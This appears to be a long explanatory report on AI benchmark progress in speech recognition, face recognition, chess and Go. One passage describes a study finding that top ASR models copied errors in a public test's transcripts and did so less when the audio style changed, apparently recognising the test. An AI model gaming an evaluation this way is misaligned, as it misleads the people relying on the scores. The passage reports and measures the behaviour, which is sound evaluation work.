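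Mistakes in the official transcripts also accounted for some of the remaining Switchboard errors. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a linguist correct these mistakes and changed several scoring rules. Most of the corrections were needed because a script had split every contraction, such as "I'm", into separate words. With these changes, the error rate of IBM's 2021 system dropped from 4.3 to 2.3 percent.

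If the earlier results also included two points of false errors, the halving time would have been 2.1 years from 2015 to 2017 and 9.3 years from 2017 to 2021. With this rough correction to the Switchboard figures, progress still slows on both parts of the test.

### The dispute over human parity

In October 2016, Microsoft reported that its system had matched professional transcribers. The system's error rate was 5.8 percent on Switchboard, against 5.9 for the transcribers, and 11.0 percent on CallHome, against 11.3. Researchers had previously quoted a human error rate of 4 percent, which Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft traced to a "personal communication" without data. To get a better figure, they added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a transcription firm without telling the staff. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. The transcribers and the system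 both received short pieces of one speaker at a time, without the other side of the conversation.

On Switchboard, the Microsoft system's error rate was 5.8 percent and the transcribers' was 5.9 percent, a difference of only about a dozen errors, so the result was a tie. The sample of speakers was also small. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, found that the machine's error rate had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points across speakers. With 40 speakers, the standard error of the average is about 0.4 points, four times the gap between the system and the transcribers.

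IBM measured human error rates again in 2017, more carefully. Three selected transcribers each listened to the recordings three or four times, and a fourth checked their work. Their final error rates on Switchboard were 5.1, 5.2 and 5.6 percent. The best of them scored 6.8 percent on CallHome, far below the human error rate of 11.3 percent that Microsoft had measured. IBM's system scored 5.5 percent on Switchboard and 10.3 percent on CallHome, so IBM denied that machines had reached parity and called it "a distant dream" for CallHome. Microsoft's next system reached 5.1 percent on Switchboard that August, and IBM's systems matched the 6.8 percent on CallHome four years later.

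As on ImageNet, the human error rate depends on who does the work and how carefully. Stolcke and Droppo note that IBM picked its best transcriber using scores from the test itself, and that using more transcribers, or letting them confer, could lower the error rate further. An earlier study of similar calls found that very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5 percent of words, and quick ones on 9.6 percent. By 2017, machines had matched ordinary professional transcription on Switchboard, but probably not the best people can do.

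IBM also objected that 36 of the 40 test speakers appear in the training recordings, some in up to eight conversations, so a network could learn their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on Microsoft's system, whose average error rate was 5.9 percent for the familiar speakers and 7.5 percent for the four new ones. The human transcribers showed nearly the same gap, 6.0 against 7.7 percent, although they had never trained on any of the voices. The new speakers were probably harder to understand, but four people are too few to rule out an advantage for the machine.

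Results on other recordings were less favourable to machines. IBM's 2017 system had an average error rate of about 8 percent over six test sets. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 7.2 percent on calls from the 2002 NIST test, even though the team had used those calls to tune it. IBM reported an error rate of 6.0 percent for human transcribers on the full 2002 test.

Microsoft did not tune its systems on the 2000 test, but Tüske and colleagues tuned some settings on it to reach a 4.3 percent error rate. They caution that this tuning, the shared speakers and a possibly inflated human error rate could explain why their system beat people. They also found improvements on calls from other years, so tuning doesn't account for all of the gain.

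The remaining human and machine errors looked much alike. Stolcke and Droppo showed conference visitors a human and a machine transcript of the same sentence, alongside the correct text. The visitors identified the human transcript in 188 of 353 trials, little better than chance. One clear difference was that the machine often mistook "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn, for "uh-huh", which listeners use to encourage the speaker to go on.

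By 2022, anyone could buy this accuracy cheaply. Faria and colleagues measured a 4.5 percent error rate on their corrected test for Microsoft's commercial service, which cost about 3 cents a minute. Two human transcription services that charged $1.25 and $2.75 a minute had error rates of 4.8 and 4.3 percent. The human transcribers left out more words, but a larger share of the words they wrote were correct, about 97.4 percent compared with 96.4 percent for Microsoft's service.

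### Meetings, overlapping voices and accents

Switchboard calls lack much of what makes speech hard to follow. The callers are native English speakers and mostly American, there is little background noise, and each person has a separate audio channel. In a meeting room, microphones may be metres from the speakers and pick up several voices at once.

A series of contests called CHiME tests systems under such conditions. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the two latest rounds. It reports that the best error rates were still above about 20 percent on AMI, a set of office meetings from 2005, and around 11 percent on a newer set of short meetings. These error rates also include correct words that the system assigned to the wrong speaker, so they are not directly comparable with Switchboard's.

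Overlapping speech causes recognition errors even in ordinary conversation. *The timing bottleneck* (2023) tested recognizers on everyday talk in several languages and found error rates far above 5 percent. The systems missed about half of the turns in which one person talked over another.

Error rates also differ between groups of speakers. In 2017, Hannun called accents one of the most visible weaknesses of speech recognition and attributed the problem to training recordings, most of which were of American English. A good recognizer for American accents alone needed more than 5,000 hours of transcribed speech, and no one could collect that much for every dialect. Human transcribers in one comparison also did worse on other accents, though Hannun suspected this was because most of the transcribers were American.

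### Much more audio, and tuning to public tests

Developers have since turned to training on recordings with rough transcripts or none at all, which are far easier to collect. OpenAI's Whisper is a well-known model trained this way. According to Cornell and colleagues, adapting such a model to a new task has become the standard approach and is the main reason CHiME teams gave up hidden Markov models. Alibaba's recent Qwen3-ASR was trained on 40 million hours of audio, about 20,000 times as much as the Switchboard systems used.

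Competition has moved from Switchboard to public rankings. The largest comparison here is the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which covered 86 models from 26 organizations on 12 datasets by March 2026. Its test data are public, so developers can tune their models to them. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a company that develops voice AI, looked for signs of such tuning in eleven models in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026).

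The main test used VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches in which about 3 percent of the words in the official transcripts appear to be wrong. For example, where a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", the transcript has only "Mr President". A model that follows the audio should write what the speaker said. The six models with the lowest error rates, 5.4 to 5.8 percent, reproduced the faulty version in 18 to 30 percent of cases. Models with error rates of 6.5 percent or more did so in at most 10 percent of cases. Copying 30 percent of the faults instead of 10 percent lowers a model's measured error rate by about 0.6 percentage points, nearly the whole difference between the two groups.

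The models could still transcribe these words correctly. When a synthetic voice read the same sentences, or when the researchers added unrelated conversation to the end of a clip, several models copied far fewer of the faults. They evidently detected the style of the test recordings and imitated the test's transcripts. It is unclear how they learned to do this. The overlap in speakers between the training and test data doesn't explain it, since the models copied just as many faults for speakers who appear only in the test data.

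In May 2026 the leaderboard added private test sets to guard against benchmark-specific tuning and leaked test data. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the default average still uses only the public test sets. Small gains on that average are therefore weak evidence of better recognition.

### Hannun's forecast for 2030

Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, expected accuracy to improve less dramatically in the 2020s than in the 2010s, and predicted changes in how people build and use recognizers instead. With about three years left, these predictions have a mixed record.

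Hannun predicted that large pretrained models would become as common in speech as in text, and they already have. He expected them to be trained mainly on audio without transcripts, but models such as Whisper were trained on audio with imperfect transcripts.

Hannun also predicted that researchers would stop publishing papers whose main result is a lower error rate on a standard test, possibly well before 2030. This fits Switchboard, where little room for improvement remained after 2021, but not the field as a whole, since dozens of models now compete on the *Open ASR Leaderboard*. Hannun was more accurate in predicting that the work would shift from research laboratories to engineering teams at well-funded companies.

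Another forecast was that recognizers would give other programs several possible transcripts with probabilities, so that those programs could allow for mistakes. Language models may have made this less necessary. Cornell and colleagues found that a language model summarized meetings about equally well whether the transcripts had error rates of around 11 percent or above 50 percent.

Hannun also expected machines to produce 99 percent of transcripts by 2030, with people checking the difficult ones. The prices that Faria and colleagues recorded make that plausible, but they don't measure how much of the work machines already do. His prediction about voice assistants has proved the least accurate. He expected their ability to hold a conversation and answer questions on many subjects to improve only in small steps, but large language models have since improved both enormously.

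## Face recognition in US government tests, 2010 to 2026

Face recognition improved even faster than image classification once developers adopted deep learning. In a NIST test, the best software failed to find a person in a large photo database in about 4 percent of searches in 2013 and 0.2 percent in 2018. Vendors never see the test photographs, so the results are unusually trustworthy. But NIST ran the test only three times between 2010 and 2018, so the timing and shape of the speedup are uncertain.

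### Tests on hidden photographs

NIST long called its programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) and now calls it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Most of the test photographs are police mugshots. NIST does not train the software, which stays fixed throughout the test.

Face recognition vendors have neither the test photographs nor the names, so they cannot train on the test, study their failures one by one, or learn the quirks of its labels. ImageNet contestants had the test images but not the labels, and developers on the public speech leaderboard have both the recordings and the transcripts.

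A vendor can still submit several versions and advertise the best one. In 2018 NIST accepted up to seven programs from each developer and gave technical feedback between rounds. Luck has little effect on the best score, because the main test has 154,549 searches for people who are in the database. At a miss rate of 0.3 percent, the standard error is about 0.014 percentage points.

NIST cannot see how a program works or what data its developer used to train it. Most university groups do not take part in the tests, so the results mainly reflect commercial products and may lag behind research.

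### Misses, false matches and the threshold

In a one-to-many search, a program compares one photograph with a gallery, which may hold photographs of millions of people. It converts each face into a template, a list of numbers, and scores how similar the photograph's template is to each template in the gallery. It then lists candidates, with the highest score first.

A miss is a search that fails to return a person who is in the gallery. A false match is a search that returns someone when the person searched for is not in the gallery. The operator can set a threshold, a minimum score below which the program returns no one. In this invented example, a program searches for eight people, four of whom are in the gallery.

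| Person | Score of the correct match | Highest score of anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| E | Not in the gallery | 0.66 |
| F | Not in the gallery | 0.57 |
| G | Not in the gallery | 0.48 |
| H | Not in the gallery | 0.41 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program finds A, B, C and D but returns false matches for E and F, so the miss rate is 0 and the false-match rate is 50 percent. At 0.6 it misses D and returns a false match only for E, so both rates are 25 percent. At 0.7 it misses C and D but returns no false matches.

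Without a threshold, the program always returns its best guess, so all four absent people produce false matches. If only the top candidate counts, D is a miss because a stranger scores higher. NIST uses this "rank-one" miss rate, 25 percent here, for its headline results. It suits police investigations, where an officer looks through the candidates. An office that checks thousands of driving licence applications a day for duplicates needs a high threshold, because its staff cannot review a list for every applicant.

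### Twenty times fewer misses

NIST (2018) reported that 5 percent of searches failed in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. The failure rate therefore fell by a fifth between 2010 and 2014, then to a twentieth of its 2014 level by 2018.

The 2014 figure comes from software that vendors submitted in October 2013. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) repeated that test exactly, with the same gallery of 1.6 million people.

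| Type of miss | Best, October 2013 | Best, June 2018 | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 4.2 |
| Correct person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 4.3 |
| Correct person below a threshold that allows false matches in 1 of 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% | 2.6 |

The rank-one miss rate halved every 13 months on average, compared with every 17 months for the ImageNet error between 2011 and 2015. With the strict threshold, it halved every 21 months. The headline 20-fold reduction in misses therefore applies when a person reviews the candidates, while the reduction for automatic decisions was only sixfold.

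Progress was much slower before 2013, however the data are read. The rounded rates of 5 and 4 percent imply a halving time of about nine years. The Japanese company NEC, which had the best software in both early tests, cut its misses by about 30 percent between 2010 and 2013, which implies a halving time of about six years. Other developers cut theirs by only about 10 percent.

The gain was also broad. NIST tested 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university in the first half of 2018, and at least 28 developers beat the best program of late 2013. Miss rates in the same test still ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50 percent.

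Grother and colleagues attribute the gain to convolutional networks, the type that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. NIST cannot inspect the programs, so their explanation rests largely on what developers told its staff. The results support it, because the best new programs tolerated turned heads and poor photographs, the variations that researchers had designed face networks to ignore. Training sets had also grown, from photographs of roughly 10,000 people in the early research to roughly 10 million. The tests cannot separate the effects of the new method and the additional data.

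### Jump or faster trend

Three tests in eight years are too few to show whether the gain after 2013 was a one-off jump or a faster trend, or when it began. The best miss rate fell from 4.1 percent to 0.23 percent between the last two tests, and different paths fit those results. If the rate had halved steadily, it would have been about 1 percent in February 2016, halfway between the tests. If the old pace had continued until a jump in 2017, it would still have been about 3.4 percent then, and if the jump had come in 2014, it would already have been about 0.3 percent.

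Deep networks for comparing faces were available by 2014, when Facebook researchers published DeepFace. But vendors improved at different times, sometimes in large jumps. Between February and June 2018, some cut their misses by up to a factor of five.

NEC is the most striking case. In June 2018 its program failed to rank the correct person first in 3.2 percent of searches of a new gallery of 12 million people. By October, NEC had cut that rate tenfold, to 0.31 percent, the best result of that round. The best rate in the industry fell by about a third over the same four months, from Microsoft's 0.45 percent. A series of such jumps at different companies could add up to a fairly smooth trend in the overall record.

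### Whether the "revolution" continued

In 2018 Grother and colleagues called the change since 2013 a "revolution" and left open whether it would continue or become more "evolutionary". We can't tell from the original test which happened, because NIST moved to a larger and harder set of mugshots. With galleries of the same size, programs missed about twice as many people on the new set at most thresholds, so the 0.23 percent from the old set isn't directly comparable with NEC's 0.31 percent.

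On the new set, the fast pace continued through 2018. The fall from 0.45 to 0.31 percent is a drop of about a third in four months, faster than the average since 2013. Faulty test images hid part of the gain. Some searches used side views, pictures with no face in them or photographs filed under the wrong person. NIST (2019) calculated miss rates without the known cases. On that basis, the best rate halved in four months, from 0.27 percent for Microsoft's June program to 0.13 percent for NEC's.

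After 2018, this measure had little room to improve. NIST (2021) removed faulty images from the test set, which lowered every program's miss rate, so later results are closer to the corrected figures than to the original ones. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, the French company Idemia led in February 2023 with 99.88 percent of people found in the 12-million gallery. NEC led with the same score in the early 2024 round. NIST set the threshold for that comparison so that 3 in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery produced a false match, according to SEN.news' *NEC Aces NIST 1N Test*.

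The resulting miss rate, 0.12 percent, is almost the same as NEC's corrected rate of 2018. But the 2018 rate was measured without a threshold, so the newer software did about as well under a harder condition. That is progress, though the two figures cannot be used to calculate a halving time.

One-to-one tests, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person, give a clearer picture of recent years. NIST has run them continuously since 2017. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) compared the ten best programs from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Klare works for the vendor ROC, formerly Rank One Computing, but used NIST's public results.

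| Photographs | Fall in error over about three years | Approximate halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | Almost none | No clear trend |
| Border kiosk photographs | 1.3-fold | 8 years |
| Visa photographs against border photographs | 1.5-fold | 5 years |
| Faces turned more than 45 degrees | More than 3-fold | Less than 2 years |

Klare described the fall in error as exponential from 2017 to 2022 and slower since 2023. He suspected that the mugshot test had saturated. If all the leading programs fail on the same pairs of photographs, the labels may be wrong, or the images may be too poor for anyone to match. He proposed much stricter limits on false matches, because the one-to-many mugshot tests, which are stricter in this respect, still showed improvement.

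Individual vendors kept improving quickly for longer because many were catching up with competitors. Slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, show Rank One's miss rate falling from 31 percent in 2018 to under 0.3 percent in 2023, with false matches limited to 1 in 100 searches. An NEC program had already reached 0.4 percent on mugshots under the same limit in October 2018. Rank One's miss rate halved more than six times, but most of that improvement matched what NEC had already achieved.

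The newest results are from IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which announced in August that it led all the one-to-many mugshot tests and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. That would be at least 0.7 halvings in roughly a year, close to the pace of 2013–2018. However, the announcement compares the new program with the company's own earlier one and gives no miss rate, so the best result in the industry may have improved less.

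Accuracy on good frontal portraits improved rapidly until at least late 2018, but gains had slowed by about 2023. Rapid improvement continued on side views, where programs still made far more errors. In 2018 a few programs matched side views to frontal mugshots almost as accurately as the best software of 2010 had matched two frontal photographs. By 2025, Klare reported, several programs ranked the correct person first in about 95 percent of such searches in a gallery of 1.6 million.

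### Old photographs, poor photographs and masks

Patrick Grother of NIST gave a talk in June 2026 titled "Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?" According to Liguori (2026), in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, he answered that accuracy is close to 100 percent only when the program is recent, the person is in the gallery, and the photograph is recent, unaltered and reasonably clear.

Ageing affects some programs far more than others. In tests described in NIST's 2019 report, programs had to find 3.1 million adults from later photographs. NEC's program failed to rank the correct person first in 0.3 percent of cases when the photographs were up to two years apart, and in 0.4 percent after 14 to 18 years. Microsoft's rate rose from 0.3 to 1.6 percent. With a threshold that limited false matches to 1 in 1,000, NEC's miss rate rose from 0.7 to 2.7 percent and Microsoft's from 2.7 to 25.9 percent. After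 14 to 18 years, Microsoft's program usually put the right person first, but often with a score too low for an automatic decision.

Teenagers are harder to recognize because their faces change quickly. In a 2024 test of a Clearview AI program, Grother, Ngan and Watson report miss rates of 15.5 percent for girls and 22.3 percent for boys when the second photograph was taken ten years after the first. The same program worked best on people aged 30 to 60.

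Poor photographs cause even more errors. In the October 2018 round, the best rank-one miss rate was 0.3 percent on mugshots, 0.8 percent on webcam pictures and 3.3 percent on "wild" photographs by journalists and amateurs. When false matches were limited to 1 in 100 searches, as they would be if no one reviewed the candidates, the best miss rates were 0.4, 1.3 and 30.6 percent respectively.

NIST has studied masks since 2020 in a series of reports separate from the mugshot record, which does not cover them. Apple warns that its Face ID system is more likely to confuse twins, siblings or young children when the user wears a mask.

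### Twins and the limit on false matches

A strict threshold is difficult even with good photographs, because some different people look almost the same. When only 1 in 1,000 searches could produce a false match, the best miss rate in the 12-million gallery was 10.7 percent in June 2018 and 5.8 percent by October. NIST found that misses rose steeply once operators tried to reduce false matches much below 1 in 400 searches.

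Grother (2025), in *NIST’s Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, showed gains since 2018 but reported that the curve still "hits a wall" at this end. He suggested twins as a possible cause. Twins make up about 3 percent of US births, so a gallery of 12 million people probably contains hundreds of thousands of them. In 2018, none of five leading programs could tell identical twins apart. Programs can also confuse ordinary siblings. When NIST searched the gallery with a photograph of NIST researcher Mei Ngan's sister, ten programs ranked Ngan first, although with weak scores.

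Some of these errors may therefore be due to the faces themselves rather than the software, so a plateau at very low false-match rates would not by itself show that developers had run out of ideas.

### Differences between demographic groups

In December 2019, NIST published a study that tested nearly 200 programs on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* reports that most of the programs were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

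The differences in miss rates are fairly small. For one competitive US program, Grother, Ngan and Watson report miss rates of 0.16 to 0.54 percent in one-to-one comparisons, depending on the person's country of birth. They attribute much of this gap to photography, because cameras often underexpose dark skin and lose detail that the program needs. Better cameras and lighting can reduce the gap.

False-match rates differ much more between groups, by up to a factor of 1,000 in some programs, even with excellent photographs. False matches are more common among women, the very young and the old, and people from Africa and Asia. But some Chinese programs have their lowest false-match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Grother, Ngan and Watson recommend more diverse training data as one remedy.

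Recent programs vary widely in how much their false match rates differ between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives three examples from one-to-many searches. One program produced about 200 times as many false matches for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Another produced 19 times as many for West African women as for Eastern European women. With a third program, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

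These ratios depend partly on how many women from each region are in the gallery, since a larger group offers more chances for a false match. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 Eastern European and 10,675 West African women. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of women from the same region, a gallery with equal numbers from each region would reduce the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold and increase the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold.

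Large gaps between groups remained in 2026. Liguori's notes on Grother's June talk give error rates from about 1 in 16,000 for one group to 1 in 72 for another. A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. An operator can protect the worst-affected group by raising that threshold, but the system will then miss more people in every group.

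## Go, chess and Atari

Games give a cleaner record of progress than tests that use photographs or recordings. Two programs can play each other thousands of times, and the rules decide who won, so the results don't depend on an answer key that may contain errors. Chess programs improved steadily for decades, with one small jump. In Go, deep learning brought a large jump in 2015 and much faster progress for the next two years. On Atari video games, programs passed the human reference score within a few years, and researchers then began to measure something else.

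### The Elo rating

The Elo rating expresses playing strength as a number, and only differences between ratings have a meaning. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or 76 percent. A lead of 400 points gives 91 percent. If there are no draws, every 120 points doubles the odds of winning, so a steady rise in Elo against a fixed opponent resembles a steady halving of an error rate.

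Unlike accuracy, Elo ratings have no fixed maximum. A new program that scores 76 percent against the current champion is rated 200 points higher, and its successor can do the same. Perfect play must set a limit, but nobody knows what rating a perfect player would have.

### Fifty points a year in chess

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings for 1984 to 2018 from a Swedish association that tests programs against each other on standard computers. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. That period includes 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue ran on special hardware, and programs on standard computers kept improving at their usual pace.

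The only notable jump came in 2008, when the best program moved four years ahead of trend. The association had just switched to faster computers with four times as many processor cores, and the average program gained 120 points. At the trend rate of 50 points a year, that accounts for 2.4 of the four years. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. It also caused large jumps on two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware, so the new software contributed too.

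Grace saw almost no further progress on these lists up to 2013, so 2008 looked like a one-off jump followed by a stall. Progress later resumed. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source program, reported in 2021 that it had gained at least 400 points in five years, or about 80 a year. That figure may be somewhat too high. A commenter in the forum discussion *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that matches between versions of the same program tend to overstate the gain.

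Estimates of what drove the long trend are rough. Grace attributes about half of it to faster hardware. Another commenter in the forum discussion credits better software with about 70 percent of the gains over 25 years.

### Neural networks in chess, and the problem of draws

Deep learning came late to chess and had a modest effect on the ratings. In December 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero started from the rules and learned by playing against itself, whereas earlier chess programs relied on years of hand-tuning for that one game. *Truth from Zero* (2017) gives AlphaZero's result against the chess program Stockfish as 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It therefore scored 64 percent, which implies a lead of 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the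 old rate. Because the match had only 100 games, the true lead could have been between about 70 and 135 points.

Stockfish adopted a small neural network in August 2020 to judge positions. Until then, it had used formulas that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network learned from the program's own evaluations of millions of positions and runs efficiently on ordinary processors. The program still searches possible moves much as before. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports a gain of about 130 Elo points, equal to 2.6 years of progress at 50 points a year or 1.6 years at Stockfish's recent pace.

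Draws now make such gains hard to measure. If two programs draw 90 percent of their games and the stronger one wins the rest, it scores 55 percent, which gives it a rating lead of only 35 points. More draws shrink the possible lead further, so ratings at the top can flatten while programs still improve.

Testers therefore often count pairs of games, in which the programs play the same opening twice with colours swapped. Stockfish 12 won at least ten times as many pairs as it lost against its predecessor. Without draws, a ratio of ten to one would mean a lead of 400 points. Stockfish 12's estimated lead was only 130 points because the ratio leaves out drawn pairs.

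### Go before AlphaGo

Go was much harder for computers than chess. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves. It is also hard to tell who is ahead partway through a game. A Go program therefore can't look a few moves ahead and apply a simple scoring formula, as chess programs did.

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, does not need such a formula. From the current position, the program follows a promising line of moves and then finishes the game with quick, partly random moves. It records who won and updates the success rate of every move along the line. The next simulation favours moves that have done well or that the program has rarely tried. After thousands of simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

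This method brought a large gain. In DeepMind's 2015 tournament, GNU Go, which used the best methods from before 2006, was rated 431, the rank of a weak amateur. Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs with tree search, was rated 1,929, the rank of a strong amateur. If GNU Go stands in for the best programs of 2006, the field gained about 170 points a year.

It is less clear that tree search raised the rate of progress. Grace measures Go programs in stones, the extra moves a weaker player gets at the start. One stone is worth roughly one amateur rank. Programs gained about one stone a year for three decades. In a contest against strong young players that ran until 2000, the pace was slightly slower and very uneven. The handicap the best program needed fell from 17 to 13 stones in one year, and at another point did not change for three years. Zen, which used tree search,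 gained close to one rank a year between 2009 and 2013. Tree search may have kept the old trend going after earlier methods stopped producing gains, but the early data are too poor to be sure, because programs rarely played in rated tournaments.

Faster computers contributed too. Doubling the computation gave a Go program roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace estimates that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in Go, as in chess.

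### How AlphaGo worked

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo combined the tree search used in earlier Go programs with two convolutional networks.

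The policy network takes the board as a 19-by-19 image and gives each legal move a probability. The team first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the human move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result. The search spends most of its time on the few moves to which the network gives the highest probabilities.

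A copy of this network then improved through self-play, in games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. The improved copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original and 85 percent against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 games per move and the network did not look ahead.

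The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorized the results, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and have the same winner. The team solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. One evaluation was then almost as accurate as using the strong policy network to play many games to the end from that position, and took 15,000 times less computation.

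During play, the search adds a bonus to each move's average result in the simulations so far and chooses the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus shrinks as *N* grows, so the simulation results gradually outweigh the policy network's probability. At the end of each line of moves, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game.

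### The dispute over AlphaGo

Researchers at DeepMind wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away. In January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, said it broke from the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. He took it as evidence that neural networks were starting to generalize as human intelligence does, and as a sign that much more powerful AI might be close.

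In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) argued that much of AlphaGo's gain came from the resources behind it. AlphaGo used far more hardware than any earlier Go program and had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people wrote most of its rivals. It also trained on a large collection of human games. Brundage pointed out that deep learning had already begun to improve other Go programs, including one from Facebook that had risen two or three ranks in a few months.

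Brundage also doubted that experts had agreed on a ten-year wait. Crazy Stone's developer had predicted ten years, but another researcher on game-playing programs had predicted five at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, about one year too early.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with different amounts of hardware, so their results can be used to check both positions. The last column of the table is each version's lead over Crazy Stone divided by 230 points, which is roughly one amateur rank and so about one year of earlier progress.

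| Program | Processors | Graphics chips | Elo rating | Years ahead of Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 | |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 5.4 |

The version that beat Fan Hui, which used 176 graphics chips, was thus about five years early, or about seven at the slower rate of 170 points a year.

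The table partly supports Brundage, since AlphaGo with a single graphics chip was barely a year ahead. But a second chip added 557 points, and the next 174 added only about 400. AlphaGo therefore needed a well-equipped single machine for most of its lead, but not a huge cluster. srconstantin's *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) concludes more generally that exponential growth in hardware brings only roughly linear growth in Elo.

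More hardware would not have brought the older programs to AlphaGo's level. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and would have needed just over five doublings to match AlphaGo's 1,202 processors. At 100 rating points per doubling, it would have reached about 2,450, still some 700 points behind, and gains usually shrink as hardware grows. AlphaGo's networks made a larger difference than the extra hardware would have. On the same 48-processor machine, AlphaGo was rated 1,457 without either network and 2,890 with both.

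### Two more years of rapid gains

AlphaGo's successors are the best evidence against a hardware explanation, because they became much stronger while using fewer chips during play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives their ratings.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Chips during play | Years of earlier progress since Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
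| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | 5 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 8 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 13 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 14 |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of recent decades, by four games to one. The rating rose by about 1,000 points a year between October 2015 and October 2017, more than four times the old pace. The win over Fan Hui was therefore the start of a faster trend that lasted at least two years.

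By October 2017, the best Go program had made 14 years of progress at the old rate in about two years, which put it about 12 years ahead of the old trend. Yudkowsky's estimate of a decade was too high for the match he was writing about, but about right for the later programs that used the technique. Converting playing strength to years is less reliable at this level because ranks near the top are closer together than amateur ranks.

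AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Its single network outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself, using tree search to choose every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests alone, so the training program adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and after three days it won their match 100 games to none. The strongest version trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

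Part of the gain came from a method developed for image recognition. The team replaced AlphaGo's older network design with one that used residual connections, as the winning entry in the 2015 ImageNet contest had, and the rating rose by more than 600 points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

Power use during play fell from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to a small fraction of that for AlphaGo Zero (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). But training AlphaGo Zero took so much computation that it strongly affected later estimates of how fast training runs were growing.

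### Open programs and ratings without human opponents

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, but open programs soon used the same methods, the best known being KataGo. A commenter in the forum discussion about chess engines reports that KataGo holds a strong amateur rank on a public server even when running on a single processor core and evaluating just one position per move. Go programs from before deep learning could not reach that rank even on large clusters.

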